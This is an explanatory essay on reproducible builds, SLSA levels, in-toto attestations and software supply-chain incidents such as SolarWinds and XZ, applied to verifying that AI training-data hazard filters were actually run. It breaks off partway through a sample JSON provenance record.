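# Reproducible builds and software supply-chain provenance applied to AI data pipelines

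## What must be linked, from a filter's source code to a training job

Software supply-chain provenance is the practice of recording how a program was made, in a form that outsiders can check. It is needed because people rarely run the source code that programmers write and reviewers read. They run a file of machine instructions that a build system made from that source, and an intruder can alter that file or the build system without changing the source. Reproducible builds, which the Debian operating system has pursued on a large scale, let a second party repeat a build and compare the results bit for bit. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification that grades how trustworthy a build's record is. The in-toto framework lets each participant sign a record of their own production step, so that a verifier can compare the records with a signed plan.

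AI training data raises the same problem in a harder form. Before developers train a model on a body of text, they run programs over it. One such program, a hazard filter, removes documents on dangerous subjects such as biological weapons. An auditor who reads the filter's source code and approves it knows what the code would do when run. But the auditor cannot tell from the code whether the developer ran it, used sensible settings, applied it to all of the text, and then trained the model on the output.

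### Why developers filter training data

A language model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, when it learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Pretraining data filtering removes unwanted documents from that corpus beforehand. The alternative, training on everything and suppressing the dangerous knowledge later, has worked poorly. Such "unlearning" methods can struggle to remove harmful content without damaging other abilities, according to *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), an account of experiments at Anthropic. Suppression is harder still for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few hundred steps of extra training, or fewer, can consistently undo the existing safeguards.

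O'Brien and colleagues, mainly at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, built a two-stage filter. The first stage searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 biology documents chosen as a harmless stand-in for real biothreat material. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the pretraining corpus, pass straight through. The rest can go to a classifier, a small model that gives each document a probability of being unsafe, and the filter drops those that score above a threshold. The researchers then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards could withstand, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities.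 They could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so filtering is at best one layer of defence.

In Anthropic's experiment on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a classifier scored every document in the corpus, and the researchers removed those that scored above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.939, the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Harmless abilities showed no significant drop. Other thresholds gave different trade-offs between safety and usefulness.

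In both projects the settings mattered as much as the code. When O'Brien and colleagues used the blocklist without the classifier, the filter removed 9.36% of the documents in the last phase of training. With the classifier on, it removed 4.96%. An auditor who read all the code but did not know this setting could misjudge the number of documents removed by a factor of nearly two. The filter configuration, meaning everything other than code that determines what the filter removes, therefore needs its own evidence.

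Testing the finished model helps an auditor, but it is too imprecise to replace these links. In Anthropic's experiment, the whole effect of filtering was 2.9 percentage points, with an uncertainty of 0.4 on each score, and the researchers could measure it only because they had also trained an otherwise identical model on unfiltered data. If the filter had missed a tenth of the corpus, a test like this would probably not have revealed it.

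Developers have also published little that an outsider could check. O'Brien and colleagues found that several frontier developers had mentioned filtering their pretraining data for harmful content, but that none gave precise details of what they filtered, how, how much, or how they judged the result. Developers can have good reasons for withholding some of this information. O'Brien and colleagues released their own code and models but, as a precaution, withheld the documents their filter had removed. A workable scheme has to let an auditor check a filter run without circulating a collection of hazardous documents.

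### The running example and its five links

In this example, a developer splits a corpus into 10,000 files, called shards. A hazard filter reads them and writes 10,000 filtered shards totalling 9.6 TB. One commit, an exact saved state of the source repository, fixes the filter's code. The filter's configuration consists of one blocklist and one classifier with a threshold of 0.80. Documents that match the blocklist go to the classifier, and the filter removes those that score 0.80 or more. A second program tokenises the remaining text, converting it into the numbered word fragments that a model processes, and shuffles it into 2,000 training shards. A training job reads those shards and produces the model's weights, the numbers that the developer eventually releases or deploys.

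To get from the code the auditor approved to the weights, five links need evidence.

| Link | What the evidence must show | One way it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed source to running program | The program that ran came from the approved commit | The build machine inserts other code |
| Program, configuration and input to filtered shards | This program, with this blocklist and a threshold of 0.80, turned all 10,000 input shards into the 10,000 filtered shards | An engineer tries a threshold of 0.95 and forgets to change it back |
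| Filtered shards to training shards | The 2,000 training shards contain text from the filtered shards and from nowhere else | The tokeniser also picks up an old folder of unfiltered text |
| Training shards to the job | The job read these 2,000 shards and no others | Someone adds another data source halfway through |
| Job to released weights | The released weights came out of this job | The developer releases a model from a different run |

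Most of these failures do not require an attacker. In *Same same but also different*, a piece of guidance from Google Cloud, Chuvakin (2025) observes that tools for storing and tracking datasets are less mature than those for code, and that AI training often proceeds through ad hoc steps that nobody records in a central configuration. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, describe pipelines in which a small operational change, such as a new rule for routing data or retrying failed transfers, can alter a training dataset even when the data sources and training code are unchanged.

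The link from source to program must also cover the libraries the program depends on. Cesarano and Monperrus measured a typical set of 48 open-source projects that together make up an AI system, from data handling to deployment, and found that it pulled in 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. A filter would use only a fraction of that code, but an auditor who reads only the filter's own source has still read a small part of what runs.

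Cesarano and Monperrus point out that converting files between formats usually gives the same output each time, whereas training, the step from job to weights, does not. Nobody can therefore repeat a large training run and expect identical weights, and a fingerprint of the weights doesn't show which procedure made them. For the steps before training, repeating the work and comparing the results is at least a realistic aim.

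### Digests, signatures and attestations

Evidence for any of these links has to identify files exactly. Engineers do this with a digest, a short fingerprint that a cryptographic hash function computes from a file's contents. A file name is not enough, because anyone can put new contents under an old name. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte digest for a file of any size. Changing a single letter in one of the filtered shards gives that shard an entirely different digest. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 digest, so engineers treat matching digests as proof that the files are identical.

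A manifest is a list of files with their digests. The manifest for the filtered shards would have 10,000 lines, each with a shard's name and digest.

A Merkle tree condenses such a list into one value. The developer joins the digests in pairs and hashes each pair, then pairs up and hashes the results, and continues until a single digest, the Merkle root, remains. For four shards with digests d₁ to d₄, where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two values end to end:

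root = H( H(d₁ ‖ d₂) ‖ H(d₃ ‖ d₄) )

A change to any shard changes the root. The tree also allows short proofs that a shard belongs to the set. For the third shard, the developer supplies d₄ and H(d₁ ‖ d₂). The auditor computes d₃ from the shard itself, works out the root, and compares it with the published one. With 10,000 shards the pairing takes 14 rounds, so a proof needs at most 14 digests, or 448 bytes, compared with 320,000 bytes for the full list of digests. A developer who will not publish the data can therefore publish the root at the time of the filter run, keep the shards private, and later show an auditor a few of them with proof that they were in the set when the root was published.

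A digest identifies a file but doesn't show where it came from. Similarly, the Merkle root of 10,000 shards doesn't show whether they were filtered. Someone has to state where the files came from, and a digital signature ties that statement to whoever makes it. The signer uses a private key to compute the signature from the message, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this key signed exactly this message. If the developer signs the Merkle root of the 2,000 training shards, it cannot later pass off a different set as the one it signed for.

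An attestation can record these pieces together. SLSA's *Software attestations* defines it as authenticated, machine-readable metadata about one or more software artifacts, where an artifact is any file or set of files that a step produces. An attestation has a subject, which identifies the artifacts, a predicate, which contains claims about them, and a signature, which shows who is making the claims. The in-toto *Statement layer specification* identifies each subject by its digest. For the filter run, the subject could be the digest of the filtered shards' manifest, and the predicate could contain the commit, the threshold of 0.80 and the digests of the blocklist, the classifier and the input manifest. If the tokenising step's attestation lists the same filtered manifest among its inputs, the auditor can join the two records by comparing digests.

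### What a valid signature leaves open

All of this depends on the claims being true, which a signature does not verify. If an engineer writes "0.80" in the record of a run that used 0.95, the signature on that record is still valid. A damaging incident in the software industry in 2020 showed this limitation.

The company SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their computer networks. In December 2020 the security company FireEye disclosed that some Orion updates contained a backdoor, which it named SUNBURST. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) reports that customers had downloaded these updates from SolarWinds' own website, and that the infected component carried SolarWinds' genuine digital signature, dated 24 March 2020. Checking the signature would therefore not have revealed the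 backdoor.

Reviewing the source code would not have helped either. According to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, the intruders targeted the automated build system and never modified the source repository. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes the tool they installed on the build system, which checked every second whether the compiler was running. When the compiler was building Orion, the tool checked the digest of one source file to confirm that it was the expected version, so that replacing it would not break the build and alert anyone. It then swapped in a version with the backdoor and restored the original after the compiler finished. SolarWinds signed the resulting infected program. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded the affected versions, though SolarWinds estimates that the attackers later hacked fewer than 100 of them.

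The same trick would work on a hazard filter. A tool on the developer's cluster could swap in a shorter blocklist when the job starts and put the approved one back when it ends. The repository would look right before and after, but the filtered shards would still contain documents the auditor believes were removed.

Attestations carry more detail than a bare signature, but they have the same weakness. On 11 May 2026 attackers published 84 malicious files across 42 packages of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) recounts how they planted code in a cache that the project's real release process later loaded, then used that process's own credentials to publish. The resulting attestations correctly identified the repository, the workflow and the build system. Three weeks later, Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, recorded a similar attack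 on at least 32 Red Hat packages. The attacker used an employee's compromised account to push code that bypassed review, and Red Hat's pipeline built it and attested to it. The record linking source to program was accurate, but nobody had reviewed the source. For the hazard filter, the auditor therefore needs to know that the commit in the record is the one they approved.

In these cases, outsiders attacked the company. An auditor of training data also has to worry about the developer, which runs the machines, holds the keys and may have reasons to overstate its filtering. SLSA, by its own account, has no solution for malicious producers of closed-source software.

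SolarWinds responded by ending its reliance on a single build. Ramakrishna (2021), the company's chief executive, told a US Senate committee in *Written Testimony of Sudhakar Ramakrishna* that code-signing practices "have proven to be inadequate" and promised reproducible builds from several independent pipelines. Some months later SolarWinds was building its software in three separate environments, each with its own credentials, and comparing the results, so that an intruder would have to repeat the attack in all three. Such a bit-for-bit comparison is informative only if untampered builds of the same source are identical, and ordinary build tools do not guarantee this.

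## Rebuilding software bit for bit: the Debian effort

Debian is a free operating system that volunteers assemble from tens of thousands of separately built packages. Since 2013, a group of its developers has tracked down the accidental causes, such as an embedded date, that make two untampered builds of the same source differ. The Reproducible Builds project grew out of this work and now includes developers from many other systems.

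Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if anyone with the source code, build environment and build instructions can produce bit-for-bit identical copies of the specified artifacts. The distributor specifies which artifacts have to match (usually the program, but not the build log) and which features of the environment matter. Reproducible Builds' *What's in a build environment?* explains that the same source can produce different bytes in different environments, often because a newer compiler optimises code differently, so distributors should publish a description of the environment alongside each program. The description should cover at least the tools and their versions and, where they affect the result, the operating system, directory, language settings and timezone. A container, which bundles a program with the operating system files it needs, makes an environment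 easier to share, but it can also hide assumptions, such as optimisations that the build switches on for one type of processor.

### One rebuild, step by step

A Debian build starts from a source package, which contains the original developers' code and Debian's build instructions. A Debian build machine turns it into a binary package, a .deb file that users can install, and writes a small .buildinfo text file. In *ftp.debian.org* (2014), a request to the managers of Debian's archive, Jérémy Bobbio proposed this file as a record of what another party needs to repeat the build. It lists every package in the build environment, including the dependencies of dependencies.

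Bobbio, who usually went by Lunar, gave the conference talk *Stretching reproducible builds* with Holger Levsen, another of the project's organisers (Holger and Lunar, 2015). Their example was the file for txtorcon, a Python library for controlling the Tor anonymity software. The file contains the directory in which the build ran, SHA-256 digests of the source and binary packages, and a list of exact package versions, such as 4.3-11+b1 of the bash shell.

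Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, names the tools that a rebuilder runs today. The process goes as follows:

1. A server program called rebuilderd watches Debian's archive. When it finds a package to check, it starts a tool called debrebuild, which reads the .buildinfo file.
2. Two more tools, debootsnap and mmdebstrap, reconstruct the environment. They fetch the listed versions, including any that Debian has since replaced, from snapshot.debian.org, an archive of Debian's past states. They then install these versions in an otherwise empty system.
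3. A tool called sbuild repeats the build inside that system, isolated from the rest of the machine.
4. The rebuilder compares the new .deb file with the one Debian distributes. If the digests match, the package counts as good.
5. If they differ, a developer can run diffoscope to find out why.

Step 5 needs its own tool, diffoscope, because a mismatch between digests doesn't show what changed. Its maintainers explain on the Reproducible Builds (2026) mailing list that diffoscope unpacks nested archives and converts binary formats into readable text. For example, it might open two .deb files, then a compressed manual page inside each, and show that the pages differ only in a date.

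Step 2 depends on someone having kept the old packages. Debian's snapshot archive held 28 terabytes in almost 17 million files by January 2015. Reproducible Builds' July 2026 report summarises a paper by Nanni and colleagues, who tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions from F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android apps. F-Droid had earlier confirmed all of these versions as reproducible. The researchers rebuilt 83% of them, and 94% of those still matched bit for bit. Missing dependencies accounted for 76% of the failed builds, or about 13% of all versions, while only about 5% of all versions built but no longer matched. Anyone who hopes to repeat a computation years later should therefore archive its software as well as list it.

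### Why honest builds differ

Levsen's list of common causes consists of timestamps, repeated six times for emphasis, then build paths, then "all the rest". The usual suspects and their remedies are these:

| Cause | How it changes the output | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | The build writes the current time into a file | Give tools a fixed date through SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, and strip any timestamps that remain |
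| File order | The build packs files in whatever order the disk returns them | Sort the names first |
| Build path | Debugging data contain the directory where the build ran | Replace the path with a fixed one, or rebuild in the same directory |
| Locale and timezone | Language settings change how tools sort words, and the timezone changes how they write dates | Set both to fixed values before the build |
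| Parallelism | Tasks finish in a different order each time, and the build joins their results in that order | Sort the results before joining them, or run that step as a single task |
| Randomness | The build embeds random bytes or a newly generated key | Use a fixed seed, or generate the value when the program runs |

SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH is an environment variable, a named setting that programs can read when they start. It holds a time in seconds since the beginning of 1970, and tools that support it use that time instead of the current time. Debian takes the date from the latest entry in a package's changelog. If that entry is dated midnight UTC on 1 March 2026, the variable holds 1772323200, and every rebuild will write 1 March 2026 into its files. For tools that ignore the variable, Debian's developers wrote strip-nondeterminism, which removes timestamps from finished files in common formats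 such as gzip and Zip.

Build paths were harder to handle. Compilers write the full path of each source file into debugging data. According to Reproducible Builds' *History*, the Debian team first asked the compiler to substitute a standard path, but the compiler also recorded its command-line options, which contained the original path. The team then tried editing the paths after the build, but this left the entries of an internal table in a different order, so the files still didn't match. In 2014 the developers gave up on making the output independent of the build directory. They agreed on a standard directory and added its path to the .buildinfo file. Recording a build condition can take much less work than eliminating its effect, as long as rebuilders can recreate the condition.

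Some programmers introduce randomness on purpose. Reproducible Builds' April 2026 report describes Rust programs that embed random bytes during the build as a secret seed, to protect against a denial-of-service attack. The developer kpcyrd pointed out that most users get these programs ready-made from a public package archive, so the seed isn't secret. The random bytes prevent a rebuilt program from matching the original, without giving those users the intended protection.

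A build can also pass every check and still depend on something missing from its record. Reproducible Builds' May 2026 report describes a developer who failed to reproduce Arch Linux's package of grep, a text-search program, although Arch's own rebuilder had marked it as good. The build downloaded translations from a remote server, and these had changed in the meantime. The developer suggested that rebuilders retest good packages at increasingly long intervals. A data filter that downloads its blocklist at the start of a run would have the same flaw.

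### Testing packages and checking what Debian ships

Debian has two public services that measure different aspects of reproducibility. The older one, tests.reproducible-builds.org, builds each package twice under deliberately different conditions and compares the results. Over the years it has varied the time, file order, user name, host name and locale. Developers can also use disorderfs, a file system that scrambles the order of files, so that builds that rely on the order fail at once. These tests are good at finding fragile packages, but they can't detect an attack on Debian because both builds take place on the test machines and neither result goes to users.

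The newer service, reproduce.debian.net, tries to recreate the .deb files that Debian distributes from their .buildinfo files. It copies the original build conditions as closely as possible rather than varying them. As the May 2026 report points out, only this kind of comparison can reveal a compromised build system. A package might match here but fail the varied tests, for example because it is reproducible only when built in the same directory. That would be a nuisance for developers, but users would still have evidence that their copy came from the published source.

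The two services therefore report different figures for forky, the code name of Debian's next release. At the end of May 2026, the varied tests by Reproducible Builds had reproduced 35,675 of 37,469 source packages (95.2%) on amd64, the standard PC architecture, and another 1.0% had failed to build. By late June, the tests had reproduced 36,485 packages, or 95.4%. For reproduce.debian.net, Levsen reported in May that 97.2% were reproducible on amd64, with 512 source packages failing, and 98.3% among packages that work on any architecture, with 419 failing. *Reproductibilité obligatoire, tests de paquets binaires et nouvelle architecture* (Sibaud, 2026) cites a press figure of 98.29% for the latter group, but the counts beside it, 23,371 good and 414 bad, give 98.26%.

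### How Debian came to require it

Reproducible builds predate Debian's effort. Engineers at Cygnus built GNU tools reproducibly in the early 1990s, and Debian developers who raised the subject in 2000 and 2007 met little enthusiasm. Interest returned when Bitcoin users wanted assurance that nobody had tampered with their downloads, and developers wrote the build tool Gitian in 2011 to provide it. After the 2013 disclosures about global surveillance, Mike Perry made the Tor Browser reproducible because he feared malware that would attack a build process and reach millions of machines through one officially signed update. SolarWinds' customers suffered roughly this kind of attack in 2020, though on a smaller scale.

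On 15 August 2013, about thirty people attended a 45-minute session on reproducible builds at Debian's annual conference. Lunar had proposed the session at the last minute (Lunar, 2013, *Byte-for-byte identical reproducible builds?*). In September a volunteer, David Suárez, rebuilt 5,240 source packages and found that 24% were reproducible. The following January he reached 67% of 6,887, after changing how he handled build paths and switching a basic set of compilation tools to a deterministic mode. By November 2014 daily tests covered the whole archive and reproduced 13,213 of 21,448 packages, and in February 2015 the developers announced 83%. These figures come from different samples and test conditions, so they only roughly indicate the pace of progress. Much of the early gain came from repairing shared tools, since one fix there could make thousands of packages reproducible.

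The remaining packages took far longer. In 2017 Debian's policy first said that packages "should" build reproducibly. According to the Debian Wiki, the developers did not write "must" because, as of October 2018, that would have forced more than 1,250 packages out of the coming release. In May 2025 Joost van Baal-Ilić reported on Debian's news feed that over 95% of testing, the collection of packages from which Debian makes its next release, was reproducible on amd64. By May 2026 Levsen counted 4,347 reproducibility bugs that developers had fixed since the work began. Levsen thought that getting to 100% had become a political decision rather than a technical one.

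The release team made part of that decision the same month, announcing in *bits from the release team* that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". It said its software now kept new packages out of testing if reproduce.debian.net couldn't reproduce them, and existing packages if they used to be reproducible but no longer were. Packages that have never been reproducible can stay for now, the team grants exceptions on request, and it can ignore results from some architectures. The rule is therefore less strict than several news headlines suggested when they called reproducibility mandatory, but it stops the backlog of unreproducible packages from growing while developers work through it.

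### Why several rebuilders are better than one

If an intruder controls Debian's build machine and slips extra code into a package, an honest rebuilder that starts from the published source will get a different digest. To stay hidden, the intruder must also corrupt the rebuilder or persuade its operator to lie. Each additional rebuilder, run by different people on different machines, is another the intruder must compromise, and the user no longer has to trust any one of them. OpenSSF's glossary entry *Reproducible Build* describes the outcome as a consensus on the correct result, which makes any deviation suspect.

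Users can enforce this consensus when they install packages. *repro-threshold v0.1.0 released* (kpcyrd, November 2025) introduced a tool that lets a Debian machine install a package only if enough rebuilders have signed attestations that they reproduced it. The user chooses the rebuilders and how many must agree. With a threshold of three out of five, an attacker needs three dishonest rebuilders to get a bad package accepted, but three offline rebuilders can block a good one. According to the tool's documentation, docs.rs' *repro-threshold 0.1.0*, the user trusts that the chosen rebuilders will not collude in numbers large enough to defeat the threshold. Reproducible Builds' June 2026 report describes a demonstration with two rebuilders, in which an installation succeeds only if all of the package's dependencies are reproducible too.

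The tool is very experimental, according to its documentation, and nobody can yet run a whole Debian computer this way without keeping a list of packages that the tool accepts without checking. The Linux kernel is on that list, partly because a kernel build can generate a new key to sign its own modules. Rebuilders are also scarce. Levsen knew of five or six for Debian. He asked for more, then asked the audience whether they really wanted to place all their trust in him.

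False alarms are another weakness. In *rebuilderd*, kpcyrd warns users that a failed rebuild is more likely to come from non-determinism than from an attack. With 512 packages failing on amd64, a real attack on one of them could pass for an ordinary bug, and Levsen notes that there might be backdoors among the failures. Getting from 97% to 100% would therefore improve security more than such a small increase might seem to, because any mismatch would then deserve an investigation.

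Rebuilding can catch attacks that signed records miss. In the TanStack attack, a rebuilder with a clean cache would have produced different files, if the packages were reproducible. The June 2026 report also summarises a paper by Tim Bastin and Jacek Galowicz, who build their own product on two separate platforms and argue that matching digests protect better against tampering than provenance alone. How much protection this gives depends on who runs the platforms. SolarWinds' three build environments, for instance, all belong to SolarWinds. An auditor who doubts the developer of a hazard filter would want at least one rebuilder outside the developer's control.

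### Bad source and corrupted compilers

Rebuilding verifies that a program was built from a given source, but it doesn't verify that the source is safe. The repro-threshold documentation cites the example of the backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on a test machine had become slow and traced the delay to XZ. Someone who had spent about two years earning the trust of the project's maintainer had hidden malicious code in files that looked like test data. The script that activated this code during a build was in the release archives that distributions download, but not in the public source repository. Any number of rebuilders starting from the release archive would have produced the same backdoored library.

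The case also shows that "the source" needs a precise meaning. A rebuild from the repository would have differed from one made from the archive, and someone might have asked why. But matching a published archive to a commit is often difficult. In a study of 2,984 Python packages described in the July 2026 report, the usual method of looking for a version label in the repository failed for 15%. The hazard filter's auditor should insist that the build start from the approved commit itself, not a repackaged copy.

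A less obvious danger is a compromised compiler. Ken Thompson, co-creator of Unix, described the attack in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. An attacker alters a compiler in two ways. When it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password. When it compiles its own source code, it adds both alterations to the new compiler. The attacker then restores the compiler's original source code, but every compiler built with the altered one still contains the attack. If all rebuilders use the altered compiler, their results will match, so comparing them will not reveal the attack.

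David A. Wheeler developed a reply called diverse double-compiling. Let s be the compiler's source code, A the suspect compiler that supposedly came from s, and T an unrelated compiler. Writing C(s) for the program that a compiler C produces from s, the check is:

X₁ = T(s)

X₂ = X₁(s)

Is X₂ identical to A(s)?

X₁ and A contain different machine instructions because different compilers produced them. If both are faithful to s, they behave the same way, so their outputs when compiling s, X₂ and A(s), should be identical. If A contains Thompson's attack, A(s) will contain it too, but X₂ will not unless T carries a matching attack. The comparison can still work if T has other faults. Like ordinary rebuilding, it requires compilation to be deterministic.

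Supporters of bootstrappable builds instead try to reduce the amount of ready-made machine code that anyone has to trust at the start. Notes from a 2017 meeting, in Reproducible Builds' *Reproducible Summit III event documentation*, give the size of this starting code for the GNU Guix system as 218 MB. The participants accepted that they could never eliminate the need for trust, but thought they could make it very small. Reproducible Builds' February 2026 report mentions a recent C compiler, Laurent Huberdeau's pnut, which can build itself, and then a second C compiler, from readable source and any standard Unix command shell.

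The June 2026 report includes a broader objection from Kenichiro Muto and Kuniyasu Suzaki. They argue that a rebuild repeats the stated environment and can't establish that the original build used the intended tools and inputs, so it may reproduce a compromised build without anyone noticing. If a .buildinfo file lists a malicious version of a tool, a rebuilder will install it. Muto and Suzaki propose recording which files a build opens, and others run builds on hardware that signs a record of each build. For a hazard filter, a corrupted compiler is probably the auditor's smallest concern, since a dishonest developer can achieve much more with much less effort by changing a threshold. Checking the list of tools for anything unexpected is still worth doing because it takes little time.

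### The gap in Python packaging

Most data pipelines are written in Python, which has much less of this infrastructure. Python developers usually publish libraries on the Python Package Index (PyPI) as both a source archive, called an sdist, and a ready-to-install file, called a wheel. A program called a build backend makes the wheel. Even libraries that contain only readable Python code go through this step, so a compromised backend could insert malicious code into their wheels.

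*What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, an August 2026 post by Brett Cannon, a long-standing developer of Python, describes what the language lacks for reproducible builds. Neither sdists nor wheels record which source code they came from. Wheels have a place to list the tools that built them, but nothing fills it in automatically, and sdists have no such place. Python therefore has no general equivalent of Debian's .buildinfo file. Cannon proposes that build backends record the environment themselves, which would spare library developers extra work. Companies that already rebuild packages for their own use could then report successes to PyPI, which would display them. Cannon wants reproducibility to be a perk and never a requirement, whereas Debian can turn away a package that isn't reproducible.

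Dietrich and White (2026), in *No Snake Oil*, measured how far PyPI is from Debian's figures by trying to rebuild 10,449 releases of popular pure-Python packages with two existing tools, macaron and oss-rebuild. Macaron produced a wheel for 68.0% of the releases and oss-rebuild for 56.5%, but only 15.4% and 19.1% of those wheels, respectively, were identical to the published ones. Each tool therefore reproduced only about one in ten releases exactly.

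The most common obstacle for macaron was identifying the source repository. Even when a tool found the repository, it could still pick the wrong commit. For version 1.5.2 of the freezegun library, macaron relied on a genuine, signed provenance record that named the commit that had started the release process. That process then updated the version number in a later commit, so macaron built version 1.5.1 instead.

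Many of the mismatches were harmless. Wheels include a small file that names the build tool and its version, and another that lists the digest of nearly every file in the wheel, so one trivial change shows up twice. Dietrich and White therefore wrote a tool that puts both wheels into a standard form before comparing them. For example, it removes comments from the code and ignores the version of a known build tool. Among rebuilds that started from matching source, this raised the share they could accept to 60.2% for macaron and 78.9% for oss-rebuild. However, users must now trust the rules that decide which differences are harmless. Dietrich and White had to guard against an attacker planting fake entries to make a malicious wheel look equivalent to a clean one.

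Their study also left out 1,731 releases with compiled components, which neither tool can rebuild. Numerical and tokenising libraries usually contain such components, so a hazard filter and its classifier would almost certainly depend on some of them. The filter's developer can at least list the digest of every wheel it installs, so that a rebuilder can install exactly the same files. That would make the two runs comparable, but both parties would still rely on whoever built the wheels.

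## SLSA levels and the provenance record

Users who can't rebuild a program, or the compiled Python libraries it needs, have to rely on provenance, an attestation that states what produced an artifact, from which inputs and with which parameters. Its value depends on who wrote it and how easily someone else could have interfered. SLSA grades this on two scales, called tracks. The Build track has levels 0 to 3 and covers the step from source code to finished file. The Source track, added in version 1.2, has levels 1 to 4 and covers how the source code was created and changed.

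The Build track assumes a build platform, such as GitHub Actions or Google Cloud Build, that runs builds for many customers, or tenants. A tenant requests a build by supplying a few values, such as the location of a repository. The platform's control plane, the software that manages all the builds, then starts the build in an environment it has set up, where the tenant's build script can run any commands. From level 2 up, the control plane writes the provenance, and the levels largely measure how well the platform prevents the build script from tampering with that record.

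### The build levels

| Level | The producer must | The platform must | Stops | Does not stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Do nothing | Do nothing | Nothing | Any attack |
| 1 | Build in a consistent way and give users the provenance | Generate provenance automatically, including the output's digest | Mistakes, such as a release from the wrong commit | Anyone willing to write a false record |
| 2 | Build on a hosted platform, not on someone's own computer | Generate and sign the provenance itself | Changes to the file or the record after the build | An attacker who interferes with the build or gets at the signing key |
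| 3 | Choose a platform that meets level 3 | Isolate builds from each other and keep the signing key away from build steps | Tampering by other builds or by people with access to the project | Malicious platform administrators, bad source code, bad dependencies |

Level 1 provenance may be incomplete and unsigned, and SLSA's *Build* describes it as "trivial to bypass or forge". It still helps an honest team catch mistakes. If an engineer accidentally builds a release from a local copy with unfinished changes, the record will show a commit that the official repository doesn't contain, although a dishonest engineer could replace it with a commit from the official repository.

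At level 2 the control plane fills in the record and signs it. Altering the file afterwards changes its digest, and altering the record invalidates the signature. Forging a record requires a deliberate attack on the platform. That attack may be easy, because level 2 sets no minimum strength for the platform's defences, but having to carry it out should deter people with something to lose, such as employees who could be fired.

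Level 2 allows the tenant's build to supply the digest of the output file. An attacker could use this to claim falsely that a build from their own repository produced Acme's genuine program, but they would gain nothing by it. They could make the same claim true by copying Acme's file into the build and outputting it unchanged, and a verifier who expects Acme's repository will reject the record in either case.

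SLSA illustrates the need for level 3 with a platform that runs all of a project's builds on one machine under one user account. An attacker starts a build that waits for a second build to begin, then replaces the second build's source files. The second build's provenance lists the official source and carries a genuine signature, but the program contains the attacker's code. The SolarWinds intruders used much the same method. Level 3 therefore requires a new environment for every build and forbids any influence between builds that run at the same time. The platform must also prevent builds from putting false entries in a cache that other builds use. Attackers exploited this kind of weakness at TanStack in May 2026.

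Level 3 sets no requirements for the build script itself, which can still download files from anywhere on the internet. An early draft of SLSA had a fourth level that required hermetic builds (builds with no undeclared inputs), a complete list of dependencies, and reproducible output. Version 1.0 dropped that level, and the specification now mentions these requirements only as future possibilities.

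Level 3 also does not protect against the people who run the platform, who may be able to log in to build machines or read the signing key. SLSA lists "insider threats" among the things level 3 prevents, but this can only mean insiders at the producer, since elsewhere the specification excludes malicious insiders at the platform. At a company that runs its own build platform, the two groups may be the same people.

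A level also applies to one build and not to the program's dependencies. A hazard filter could have level 3 provenance and still load a library with none. SLSA doesn't require the dependencies to reach the level first, because developers would then have to start with the oldest tools in the chain and work forward, even where the greatest risk lay in their own release process. Verifiers can check each dependency's provenance separately, but they can't trace the chain all the way back, because the earliest compilers in it will probably have none.

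### The Source track

Build provenance identifies a commit, and the Source track grades the controls on how that commit came about:

- Level 1 requires a version control system, so that every revision has a fixed identifier.
- Level 2 requires a history that nobody can rewrite, and a signed record, made at the time of each change, of who made it and when.
- Level 3 requires the system to enforce the organisation's own rules, such as passing a set of tests. If someone switches a rule off, even briefly, the organisation can claim continuous enforcement only from the point where it resumes.
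- Level 4, according to SLSA's *Source*, requires two trusted people to review every change to a protected branch, the line of development from which releases come.

An organisation's claims start from the revision at which it adopts the track, so they don't cover older code. Source hosts keep their detailed records in different formats, which SLSA doesn't standardise, so a verifier will usually rely on a verification summary, a short signed statement from the host that gives the level a revision has reached.

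In the attack on Red Hat's packages, a verifier that required level 4 could have justifiably rejected the unreviewed commit. SLSA does not prevent two reviewers from colluding, a reviewer from approving changes without reading them, or malicious code from passing review because it looks harmless. Attackers can also exploit exceptions to the review rule. If a project waives review for documentation, an attacker can submit a malicious program named help.md.

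### A provenance record, field by field

Suppose a company called Acme releases version 2.1 of tally, a program that counts words, after building it on a hosted platform. The provenance might look like the example below, which shortens the digests, uses made-up identifiers in place of web addresses, and omits the fixed fields that identify the format.

```json
{
  "subject": [
    {"name": "tally-2.1.tar.gz", "digest": {"sha256": "5f1c..."}}
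  ],
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "urn:example:ci:workflow-v1",
      "externalParameters": {
        "repository": "urn:example:repo:acme/tally",
        "ref": "refs/tags/v2.1",
        "workflow": "release.yml"
      },
      "internalParameters": {"machineImage": "linux-2026-10"},
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        {"uri": "urn:example:repo:acme/tally",
         "digest": {"gitCommit": "7be0..."}},
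        {"uri": "urn:example:pkg:compiler-14.2",
         "digest": {"sha256": "c93a..."}}
      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": {"id": "urn:example:ci:hosted"},
      "metadata": {
        "invocationId": "run-48213",
        "startedOn": "2026-11-03T09:14:05Z",
        "finishedOn": "2026-11-03T09:17:41Z"
      },
      "byproducts": [
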